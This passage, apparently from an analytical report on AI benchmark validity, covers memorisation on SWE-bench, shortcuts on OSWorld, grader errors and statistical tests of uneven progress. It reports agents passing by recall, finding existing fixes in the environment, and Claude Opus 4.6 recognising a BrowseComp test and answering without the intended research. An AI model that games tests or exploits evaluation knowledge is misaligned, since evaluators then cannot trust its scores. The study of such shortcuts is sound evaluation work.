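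| Review | Broken tasks | Points from broken tasks, at least | Broken tasks without the lenient ones | Points from those tasks, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7 | 23.3% | 3.6 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 14.4 | 24.7% | 5.0 |

The last column is approximate because the engineers often gave a task more than one label. Still, on either count, most of Pro's rise could have come from sound or lenient tasks. On Pro, as on Verified, agents can't reach the upper range of scores by doing only what the task descriptions ask, but the evidence that agents rely on hidden information is weaker for Pro. Lenient tests are a different problem because they give full credit for incomplete work across the whole range of scores.

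By September 2026 other benchmarks had become more prominent. In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) described the new model's coding results on Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and CursorBench.

### How much of the late gain is recall

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development and increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview after screening it for memorised repairs.

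In that screening, a Claude model compared every repair with the reference and estimated the probability that the agent had memorised it. The model looked for code identical to the reference where other solutions existed and for matching distinctive comments, and it ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic marked that task as suspicious for every model. It then recalculated the scores at every level of strictness.

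At Anthropic's reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. Filtering narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. But Anthropic did find signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. As the filter became more lenient and suspicious tasks returned, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same.

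This is good evidence that Mythos Preview's lead doesn't come mainly from copied repairs, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden requirements. If an agent remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself, its repair looks original, so the screening could easily miss it. The screening also leaves flawed tasks in the benchmark unless some model's repair looks copied, and Anthropic doesn't give separate scores for sound and flawed tasks. Outsiders have little information for checking the results. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post about the later Claude Opus 4.7, objects that Anthropic mentioned a similar screening without identifying the flagged tasks or giving the score without them.

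Results on newer tasks provide a separate check. If Claude Fable 5's advantage over Claude Opus 4.8 came only from remembering SWE-bench, it should disappear elsewhere. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, has 150 tasks written by the maintainers of open-source projects, and its Diamond subset is much harder for models than its Main subset. Senior SWE-Bench is a set of coding tasks from the company Snorkel, whose results appear in Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*. The table uses pass rates without any credit for style:

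| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Increase in odds of passing, Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 1.8 times |
| FrontierCode, Main | 28.2% | 37.3% | 48.8% | 1.6 times |
| FrontierCode, Diamond | 6.4% | 14.5% | 30.2% | 2.6 times |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 56.8% | 39.8% | 46.5% | 1.3 times |

Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 on all of them, and its gain on Pro is within the range of its gains on the newer tasks, so some of the Pro gain is real. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reassuring, because Fable 5 leads by 21 points on Pro but trails by 10 on Senior SWE-Bench. Memorisation is one possible reason, but the benchmarks also differ in tasks and harnesses. FrontierCode doesn't cleanly test for memorisation either, since its tasks derive from public code changes that a model may have seen.

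An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, puts Mythos Preview roughly three months ahead of the trend across earlier models on SWE-bench Pro and a month or two ahead on many other high-quality benchmarks. It also mentions possible memorisation. The larger lead on Pro is consistent with some memorisation on top of real progress, although the estimate is uncertain.

Private code gives the strongest protection against recall, but published results on it are limited. In 2025 Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the startups' tasks and 22.7% on the public ones, while GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7% and 25.9%. The private scores may be lower because the startups' code is harder. Tracking the gap across model generations would be more informative, because memorising public repairs can raise only the public score. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests newer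 models on private company code. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, but the benchmark has just ten tasks, so it can't show how much of an 80% score on Pro depends on recall.

Newer models have become better at repairing software, both on Verified and on other tasks, so OpenAI's verdict goes too far if it means they haven't. But above 83.6%, the size of a gain on Verified no longer shows how much better a model has become at repairing bugs from their descriptions, because every further point depends on tasks for which the description isn't enough.

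### Sampling passes as well as failures

An audit that starts from failures misses two kinds of flawed task. The first has a hidden requirement, but an agent that remembers it may pass reliably, in which case the task is never reviewed. The second has tests so lenient that agents pass even when their repairs are incomplete. OpenAI's audit of Verified left out 362 tasks and could have missed many of both kinds among them.

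Evaluators can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of passed tasks alongside the failures. Suppose an agent passes 450 of 500 tasks. Reviewers examine all 50 failures and find 30 flawed tasks. They also examine 100 randomly chosen passes and find 8 that the agent earned through recall, guesswork or lenient tests. This suggests about 36 such passes among the 450, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 68. An audit of failures alone would have found only 30 of an estimated 66 problem tasks. Counting the suspicious passes as failures would lower the agent's score from 90% to about 83%.

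Evaluators should draw a separate, larger sample from the tasks that the newest model passes and all earlier models failed, because the latest gain comes from these tasks. They should keep this sample separate when they estimate the overall rate, since it will probably contain a higher proportion of suspicious passes than a random sample.

Reviewers should judge each task before they learn whether the agent passed it. Using the description, the project's code and the tests, they can list every detail the tests require and note where a solver could have found it. They should also check whether the tests are so lenient that an incomplete repair would pass. AI agents can do much of this work, but people should check for lenient tests themselves, because in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro the agents reported them less than half as often as the engineers did.

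After this, reviewers can read the trajectory of each passed run and trace how the agent learned each required detail. A function name that appears elsewhere in the project is a fair clue, but one that appears nowhere the agent looked must have come from memory or a guess. Agents can also find answers in the environment. CAIS found that some agents passed tasks in Pro by locating the existing fix instead of writing one, and it changed the setup to prevent this. Epoch AI likewise blocks network access on Verified and deletes each project's history after the bug report.

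Evaluators can change a task to test whether an agent remembers a hidden name or guesses it. They could replace a name such as `edit_only` with an equally natural one in both the reference repair and the tests, and leave the description unchanged. An agent that guesses from convention should do about as well on either version, while one that remembers the original name should pass the original and fail the altered version. Evaluators would need many tasks, because the two names in any single pair may not be equally easy to guess.

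Evaluators could also add the missing requirement to the description and rerun models from several generations. If an older model gains many passes and the newest gains almost none, the newest model already had the information or could infer it. The difference between their original scores on these tasks would then reflect access to unstated details more than skill at repairing code. Running the models on sound tasks with both the original and longer descriptions would show whether longer descriptions help weaker models in general.

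## Checking how passes are earned: computer-use, web and customer-service benchmarks

On SWE-bench, the suspicious passes were the ones that the task description couldn't explain. A further problem with benchmarks for computer use, web browsing and customer service is that an agent can often reach the required result by several legitimate routes. If one route doesn't need the intended skill, a higher score may not mean that agents have more of it. The tasks can also change between two evaluations, because the maintainers repair them or a website changes its design.

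### Clicking and software knowledge in 2024

OSWorld gives an agent an Ubuntu desktop and an instruction, such as to centre a document's title. The agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the elements on the screen with their positions (the accessibility tree), or both. It acts by moving the mouse and typing. A script then checks only the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took.

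*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best agent completed 12.24% of its 369 tasks, while computer science students new to the software completed 72.36%. It attributed the gap mainly to agents' difficulty in finding the right screen elements and their poor knowledge of the software.

The first version of *OSWorld* (2024) supports the first explanation. It sampled 550 failed runs and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after a detailed and correct plan. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks with screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree, which gives the exact positions of on-screen elements. On 28 tasks that an agent handled fairly well, moving the windows, shrinking them or cluttering the screen cut its success rate from 51% to between 15% and 37%.

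Agents also failed for reasons other than inaccurate clicking. The best agent, GPT-4, worked from the accessibility tree alone and still failed 88% of the tasks. The 75% figure also counts every failed run that contained a misclick, even if something else went wrong first.

A low score could partly reflect giving up. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, for instance because the software no longer has the feature, and an agent passes them by declaring them infeasible. An agent that did this on every task would score 8.1%, more than any agent scored working from screenshots alone. *OSWorld* mentions that some agents gave up easily and earned passes this way.

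### Routes around the graphical interface

Epoch AI later reviewed 361 of the tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. About 15% required only a terminal, where the user types commands. Some of these tasks ask for the command line, such as forcing a frozen word processor to quit. Others, such as installing an extension in a code editor, leave the method open.

In a further 30% of tasks, an agent could replace much of the clicking with commands or a short script. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a few lines of Python. Agents were already doing this kind of thing in 2024, when one trimmed a video with a command-line tool although it had been told to use the image editor GIMP.

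Completing a task with a script is evidence that an agent can get simple desktop jobs done, but not that it can operate a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents without them, so part of the difference between two agents' scores may come from skill at scripting.

The harness alone doesn't show whether an agent used the graphical interface or wrote code. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree or a special channel for code. But an agent with a keyboard can open a terminal and type a script, and Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet packages in a harness that offered no code tools. Finding out how often this happens requires checking the trajectories.

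High scores are nevertheless better evidence of graphical skill than low ones. If about 45% of tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface, an agent with hardly any graphical skill could score up to 45%. An agent that scores 83.5% must have passed at least 70% of the other tasks (38.5 of the remaining 55 points). This estimate assumes that the reviewers found every shortcut, but agents may use others.

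Many tasks also test how well an agent guesses the meaning of vague instructions. One asks it to align the first text box on three slides. The instruction doesn't make clear whether to move the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to groups. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people failed only 28%. That limit is too low if people sometimes passed ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly.

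### What changed in the test

| Test | Tasks | Agent and score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, April 2024 | 369 tasks, at most 15 steps | GPT-4: 12.24% |
| OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 | The same set after more than 300 repairs | CoACT-1: 60.76% |
| OSWorld-Verified, 2026 | The same set after further revisions | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 108 new and much longer tasks, at most 500 steps | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% |

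XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the first set of repairs, which took about ten people two months. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and some instructions had several reasonable readings. Some graders also rejected valid solutions. For example, the designers had marked the task of customising a code editor's background as impossible, but agents found extensions that could do it.

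Accounts of these repairs differ. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI reports that the maintainers changed most of the instructions as well as the graders, then revised another 10% of instructions after the release. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change even if the benchmark isn't edited.

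The rise from 12.24% to 60.76% therefore combines better models with better harnesses, repaired tasks and larger step limits. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on the step limit. To separate these causes, an evaluator would have to run the 2024 agents on the repaired tasks with both the old and the new step limits.

The later rise from 60.76% to 83.5% is easier to interpret, because better agents and harnesses probably account for most of it. Even if all the revised instructions, 10% of the total, had turned failures into passes, they would explain only 10 of the 23 points. Later edits and website changes could explain a few more.

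Epoch AI found that about 10% of tasks in the repaired benchmark still have serious errors, which can make a grader reject correct work or accept incorrect work. One grader for a car-rental search requires a noon pick-up time that the instruction never mentions. Another passes an agent that zooms a spreadsheet out until it is unreadable, because it checks only that the zoom level has gone down.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the 57 from OSWorld-Verified, 10 (17.5%) were not the agent's fault. In eight, the grader rejected a valid solution, and in two, the task was broken. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 29%.

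On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, the grader rejected acceptable answers in 5 of the 23 failures. Zhu and colleagues had found the same grader too lenient overall, so it can err in both directions. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, which replaced the loose text matching and added checks of the site's stored data for tasks that change it. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, and they note that no matching audit of passes exists yet.

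### What changed in the agents

Recent failures look quite different from those of 2024. Dong and colleagues labelled the earliest decisive error in each of the 122 failures that were the agent's fault. Failures to check results or react to feedback made up 39%, planning errors 35%, and errors in carrying out a plan 14%. Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen made up only 7%.

Part of this contrast comes from the labels. The largest category in the 2026 analysis, with 36 of the 122 failures, was repeating an action that had no effect. The 2024 analysis treated repeated clicking as a consequence of inaccurate clicks. Missing a button ten times in a row could therefore count as a clicking problem in the 2024 analysis and as a failure to notice feedback in the 2026 one. The 2026 figures also combine five benchmarks, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately on the type of error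 (0.41 after allowing for chance). The bottleneck has probably moved away from clicking, but these studies can't show by how much.

#### A longer test with different demands

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what it has to do. The grader applies about 27 checks per task, and a full pass requires all of them.

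Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.6% of these tasks in full. XLANG Lab and collaborators conclude that current agents fail because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks, and that basic clicking or coding is rarely the cause. In one purchasing task, a new message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and the agent keeps following the old rule.

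The new tasks are about 48 times longer, which could explain a large drop, so the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% isn't by itself evidence of a missing skill. An agent that passed each old task with probability 0.835 would almost never finish a workflow made of 48 of them in a row. A 97% success rate on each two-minute stretch would produce a score of about 21%.

Nor is the drop just a matter of strict grading. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit on average. Since the tasks it completed earned full credit, the others must have averaged 43%:

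(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 0.43

The agent missed more than half the credit on a typical unfinished task, so most failures involved more than overlooking one detail at the end.

Some evidence suggests that the content of the tasks matters as well as their length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. These tasks can still be many times longer than the old ones, so the comparison doesn't fully separate content from length. A more informative test would leave the tasks unchanged but have the harness keep an up-to-date list of every constraint and new message in front of the agent. If scores rose sharply, difficulty keeping track of information had been limiting them.

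XLANG Lab and collaborators label how an agent fared with a particular difficulty in a run, such as a rule that changes during the task. "Handled" means that the agent dealt with the difficulty, and "blocked" means that it failed because of it. "Untested" means that the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. Without the "untested" label, an agent that failed early could appear to be bad at a skill it never had to use.

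#### The same score by different routes

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same average credit on OSWorld 2.0 (49.5% and 48.9%), but GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those methods and about 37% to the graphical interface. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed an approval. The same practice with menus and buttons would probably not help both agents equally.

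Tool settings also changed the results. When Opus 4.7 could send several actions at once instead of one, its full-pass rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its average credit hardly changed. Switching to Opus 4.8 and keeping one action at a time raised the rate by about as much, to 18.5%. Each increase amounts to about five of the 108 tasks.

The new benchmark already has versions that are hard to compare. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% full passes on an August 2026 release, and notes that the run used modified tasks and grading. Comparing that figure directly with 20.6% would repeat the problem with the original OSWorld. Putting the two versions on one scale requires shared tasks or shared agents.

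### Customer service: valid solutions and the simulated user

In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a customer simulated by a language model, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database. The grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one. This comparison works well when the policy permits only one outcome, but a stronger agent may find an outcome that the designers didn't foresee.

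Anthropic gave an example from a successor, τ²-bench, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy doesn't allow, so the expected response was to refuse. The model noticed that the policy did allow a change of cabin, and that the customer could change the flight after upgrading. This solution followed the written rules, but the grader counted it as a failure.

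An airline might consider this a loophole, so the designers have to decide whether the task measures helpfulness within the rules or respect for the rules' purpose. If they accept the solution, they should correct the grader and apply it to older agents' saved runs too. Otherwise only the newest agents gain points from the correction. If they leave the grader unchanged, agents that read the policy more carefully can lose points for it, and the trend understates their progress.

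τ²-bench also offers a way to separate two of the skills behind a score. In its technical-support tasks, the customer has to carry out some of the steps, such as changing a phone's settings, so the agent must explain them clearly. In the no-user setting, the agent receives the problem and all the tools and does everything itself. The difference between the two settings gives an estimate of how much difficulty comes from working with another person rather than from solving the problem.

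Suppose an older agent solves 50% of the tasks alone and 35% with a customer, while a newer one solves 90% and 63%. Both agents keep 70% of their success rate when they have to work through the customer, so the newer agent's whole gain comes from better problem-solving. But communication now limits its score more than problem-solving does, since perfect communication would raise the score to 90% and perfect problem-solving only to 70%. The comparison is approximate because simulated customers make mistakes and the two settings also differ in tools and instructions.

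### BrowseComp: recognising a test

BrowseComp contains questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. A correct answer is supposed to show that the agent searched persistently and combined what it found. In a case Anthropic described in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested and reached the expected answer without doing the research the question was meant to require.

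The problem was how the agent obtained the answer, which was correct, so a more accurate grader wouldn't have helped. A weaker agent would probably not have recognised the test, so this way of passing emerged because agents had improved, although the question and grader were the same. Such passes reflect a kind of ability, but they don't show how well the agent would answer a question outside a benchmark.

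One such case barely changes the overall score, and such cases may still be rare. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited a related set of browsing tasks and found score-relevant shortcuts or grading faults in only 3 of 300 runs. But that rate applies to the agent and setup examined, and a stronger agent may find shortcuts that earlier ones missed.

### When the intended ability stops being necessary

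Shao and colleagues propose a general condition they call protocol validity. The protocol is everything that turns a task into a score, including the tools, the information the agent can access and the grader. A score supports a claim about an ability only while the protocol requires that ability for success.

They look for three links in each suspicious run: the protocol exposes a shortcut, such as a published answer; the agent uses it; and the agent receives credit that readers would take as evidence of the intended ability. If an agent opens a hidden file but the contents never affect its submission, the pass still counts. The second link can also be missing when the grader is at fault. In one benchmark, an empty submission received full marks without any attempt to cheat.

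To measure the effect, Shao and colleagues compare the score obtained through the shortcut with the score on the same task without it:

G = S(shortcut) − S(intended)

One task asked for a method that works out which variables cause which others. The variables happened to be listed in causal order. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the clue, so the difference, G, was 0.621.

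Across 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, the share of runs with such problems ranged from zero to 67% by benchmark. The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, where agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. These rates are uncertain because five of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, and the AI judge missed 9 of 38 copied solutions when checked against human labels. For Frontier Science, G, the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper and the remaining runs, was 0.447. The two groups may differ in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole gap.

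Applied to the cases above, the condition gives different verdicts for different claims:

| Case | Claim | Is the ability necessary for a pass? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld task solved in a terminal | The agent can operate a graphical interface | No | Too high for this claim |
| The same task | The agent can complete simple desktop jobs | Yes | None |
| τ²-bench flight change | The agent can help customers within the written policy | Yes, but it isn't sufficient | Too low |
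| BrowseComp answer after recognising the test | The agent can find obscure facts through research | No | Too high |
| Long OSWorld 2.0 workflow | The agent can complete professional computer work | Yes | None from shortcuts, but the limiting skill can change |

The condition works best for BrowseComp, where the agent got credit without the intended research. For OSWorld, the answer depends on whether the claim is about the result or the method. The condition tests passes, so it doesn't cover the flight change, which was wrongly recorded as a failure.

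Like task and outcome validity, protocol validity can hold at every score while the limiting skill changes, so it doesn't rule out construct shift.

Designers can respond to alternative routes by requiring the skill they want to test. Each of the 114 tasks in WeaveBench requires both work in a graphical interface and commands or code, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. Designers can also measure the alternative route too. For example, *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) assesses agents' use of software tools alongside their use of the screen.

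### A checklist for reading passes

Evaluators can apply these checks to a random sample of passes and to a separate sample of tasks that only the newest agent passes. The checks require complete trajectories with screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one AI judge found 8 wrongly recorded failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

1. **Claim:** Before reading any runs, write down the ability the score should reflect and whether the method matters. "Uses the spreadsheet program" and "produces the right spreadsheet" call for different verdicts.
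2. **Version:** Record the release of the tasks and grader, the tools, the step limit and the date of the run. For live websites, check that the page still worked as the task assumes.
3. **Result:** Compare the final state with the user's request before looking at the grader's verdict. Look for incomplete work that passed a lenient check, and for damage the grader doesn't examine.
4. **Route:** Note whether the agent used the screen, code, a mixture of the two, or an answer it recalled or found. Use the same categories for older agents.
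5. **Necessity:** Ask whether an agent without the intended skill could have passed in the same way. If so, keep the pass as evidence that the job got done, but don't count it as evidence of that skill.
6. **Effect:** If something looks suspicious, trace whether it affected the submission and earned credit. An odd action that changed nothing doesn't spoil a pass.
7. **Exposure to the skill:** For each skill in the claim, mark whether the agent handled the difficulty or never faced it. A pass that avoided the difficulty belongs in the second group.
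8. **Rerun:** Where possible, close the shortcut, leave the rest of the task unchanged and run both old and new agents again. If only the newer agent loses many passes, the shortcut produced part of its apparent improvement.
9. **Rejected solutions:** Read some failures by the strongest agent too, and look for valid results the grader didn't expect. If the grader changes, regrade every generation's saved runs.

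## Testing statistically whether the shift is real

Closing a shortcut and rerunning old agents costs money, and the old models may no longer be available. Statistical tests need only a table of which models passed which tasks. They check whether newer models do better or worse on some groups of tasks than their overall ability predicts. They can show that progress has been uneven, but finding no difference doesn't mean the bottleneck skill has stayed the same.

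### The Rasch model and measurement invariance

The simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each model m one ability θₘ and each task i one difficulty bᵢ:

log-odds of passing = θₘ − bᵢ

Under the Rasch model, an AI model passes a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time when its ability is two logits higher. Each additional logit of ability raises the log-odds of passing by one logit on every task, which makes precise the idea that progress is uniform.

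Measurement invariance is the condition that solvers of equal ability have equal chances on each task, whatever group or period they come from. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, gave the standard definition:

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

F is the distribution of results x, and g is the group, such as a generation of models. If the condition holds, then once we know a model's ability, knowing its release date doesn't help us predict its results. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that we can't assume this even between two language models, because developers train them on different material. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law would raise a model's average without making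 it more intelligent in general.

A task shows differential item functioning when solvers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing it. To test for this between periods, evaluators can add one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of passing = θₘ − bᵢ + δ × newₘ × hardᵢ

Here newₘ is 1 for models released after a chosen date and 0 for earlier ones, and hardᵢ is 1 for hard tasks and 0 for the rest. A positive δ means that newer models pass hard tasks more often than older models of the same ability would. Evaluators can replace "hard" with any other task property, such as how much searching a task requires.

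A nonzero δ shows that something besides overall ability affects the results, but it doesn't identify the cause. Meredith argued that bias in a test item probably comes from hidden variables irrelevant to the test's purpose. Memory of a published repair would be one such variable. But newer models could also have gained more of a relevant skill that hard tasks require.

### Rising IQ scores across generations

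Average IQ scores rose by about two to four points per decade for most of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined whether five intelligence tests were invariant between generations in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004). They weren't, so growth in the abilities the tests are meant to measure can't fully explain the gains.

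Psychologists usually check this with a linear model of each subtest's score:

score = α + λθ + error

The starting level α and the slope λ are estimated separately for each generation. If only α differs on a subtest, one generation does better on it at every level of ability. If λ differs, the subtest depends more strongly on ability in one generation than in the other. Strict invariance requires the same α, λ and error variance in both groups. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing a construct between groups, and apply the same standard to one group measured at different times.

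Later research moved from detecting the problem to predicting where it would occur. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that the content of test items can predict which ones will show the largest gains, even within a fairly uniform test. Evaluators could similarly use demand profiles to predict which tasks will be unexpectedly easy for newer models. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that average scores in Austria rose from 2005 to 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. Scores can therefore rise even as a single number becomes a poorer summary of people's abilities.

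### The case for a single scale

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method reverse these two figures, but the gap is modest either way.) This agreement is the main argument for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number.

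Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave similar, positive weights to very different benchmarks. The second, which was borderline statistically significant, separated models that were relatively good at agent tasks from those that were relatively good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The remaining components captured about as little variation as components of random data would.

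Epoch acknowledges that some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with much newer ones. For its component analysis, Epoch also filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which probably made the data look more one-dimensional.

Epoch describes two situations that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. On that view, a developer could break the pattern at any time by ceasing to invest in one skill.

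### Whether gains have moved toward harder tasks

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested whether recent progress fits a single scale. They compared models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Their first data came from METR, a research group that rates agent tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The table shows how fast success rates rose, in percentage points per year:

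| Time a person needs | Before September 2024 | After | After, as predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. A Rasch model with a single rising ability and fixed difficulties predicts the fastest gains at the same task lengths. Extra ability raises pass rates most on tasks that models pass about half the time, and as models improve, harder tasks reach that point. The move alone is therefore not evidence that newer models have a special strength on longer work.

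Meng and colleagues conclude that rising ability explains most of the apparent move, leaving only the extra gain on the hardest tasks unexplained. This holds for the location of the peak, but the Rasch model fits less well elsewhere. Success on tasks of over four hours rose about 8 points a year more than predicted, while success on tasks of one to four minutes rose 14 points a year less. Defective short tasks that no model can pass might explain the shortfall, but these figures can't confirm it.

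The comparison also favours the Rasch model, because results on hard tasks help determine each model's estimated ability. If newer models do unusually well on hard tasks, the Rasch model attributes part of that success to higher overall ability. Meng and colleagues simulated a related check, in which they fitted a model with no period effect and then looked for unexplained success on hard tasks. The check recovered only 0.016 logits of a true effect of 0.50 logits.

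#### The two-step estimate

To avoid this problem, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Models answer by writing code directly, without a harness. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, of which 322 are easy, 383 medium and 350 hard according to labels from the original human contests.

They first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and fixed it at that value. They then fitted a second equation to the hard problems:

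log-odds of passing = α × θ̂ₘ + cᵢ + δ × newₘ

Here θ̂ₘ is the fixed ability estimate and cᵢ is how easy the problem is. The factor α is how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability, compared with success on the other problems. Newer models have higher estimated ability, so a large α already predicts that they will do better on hard problems and leaves less for δ to explain. The data can't separate α from δ reliably. When Meng and colleagues estimated them together, even the sign of δ depended on where the calculation started. They therefore set α to several fixed values:

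| Assumed α | Estimated δ, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |

Meng and colleagues report a main result of +0.40, assuming that success on hard problems depends on ability exactly as strongly as success on the others. An effect of this size raises a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The raw estimate was +0.45, but they corrected it for bias because simulations with no true effect still produced about +0.08.

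The effect disappears only if α is about 1.22 or more. Meng and colleagues estimate α at 0.83, so they describe +0.40 as conservative. But when they simulated data with a true α of 1.00, the same kind of estimate came out at 0.83. The true α could therefore be close to 1.00, which would make +0.40 a central estimate rather than a conservative one.

#### How well the result holds up

The effect stays positive in most of the alternative analyses, but its size varies a lot. These estimates don't include the correction for bias:

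| Change to the analysis | Estimated δ |
|---|---|
| None | +0.45 |
| Ability estimated from easy problems only | +0.72 |
| Ability estimated from medium problems only | +0.32 |
| Only problems from the contest site Codeforces | +0.79 |
| Only problems from the contest site AtCoder | +0.30 |
| Only problems published after the model's release | +0.67 |
| OpenAI's models left out | +0.15 |
| Any other single developer's models left out | +0.44 to +0.55 |

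Memorisation is unlikely to explain the effect, which is no smaller on problems that appeared after a model's release. Giving older models more attempts did not close the gap either. They solved 3.8% of hard problems in one attempt and 7.0% within ten, while newer models solved 27.6% in one.

The dependence on OpenAI's models is more serious. Part of it comes from comparing models across developers. When Meng and colleagues compared each developer's newer models only with its own older ones, the corrected effect was +0.52. Without OpenAI's models, it fell to +0.19, with an interval that included zero. The result is good evidence about some of the strongest reasoning models but weak evidence about AI models in general.

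Flawed problems could also produce part of the effect. If a few easy problems have faulty tests, even a perfect model can't pass them all, so its estimated ability will be too low and its results on hard problems will look better than expected. This would explain why the effect is largest when only easy problems determine ability. But the +0.32 from medium problems suggests that flawed problems aren't the whole explanation, because strong models are further from the ceiling there.

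Meng and colleagues limit their claim to competitive programming, where problems are short, fully specified and easy to check. The newer period combines training in reasoning, larger models and more computation per answer, so we can't tell from the estimate which of these helped. The team also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one, so the result is less certain than its interval suggests.

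### Separating models from their harnesses

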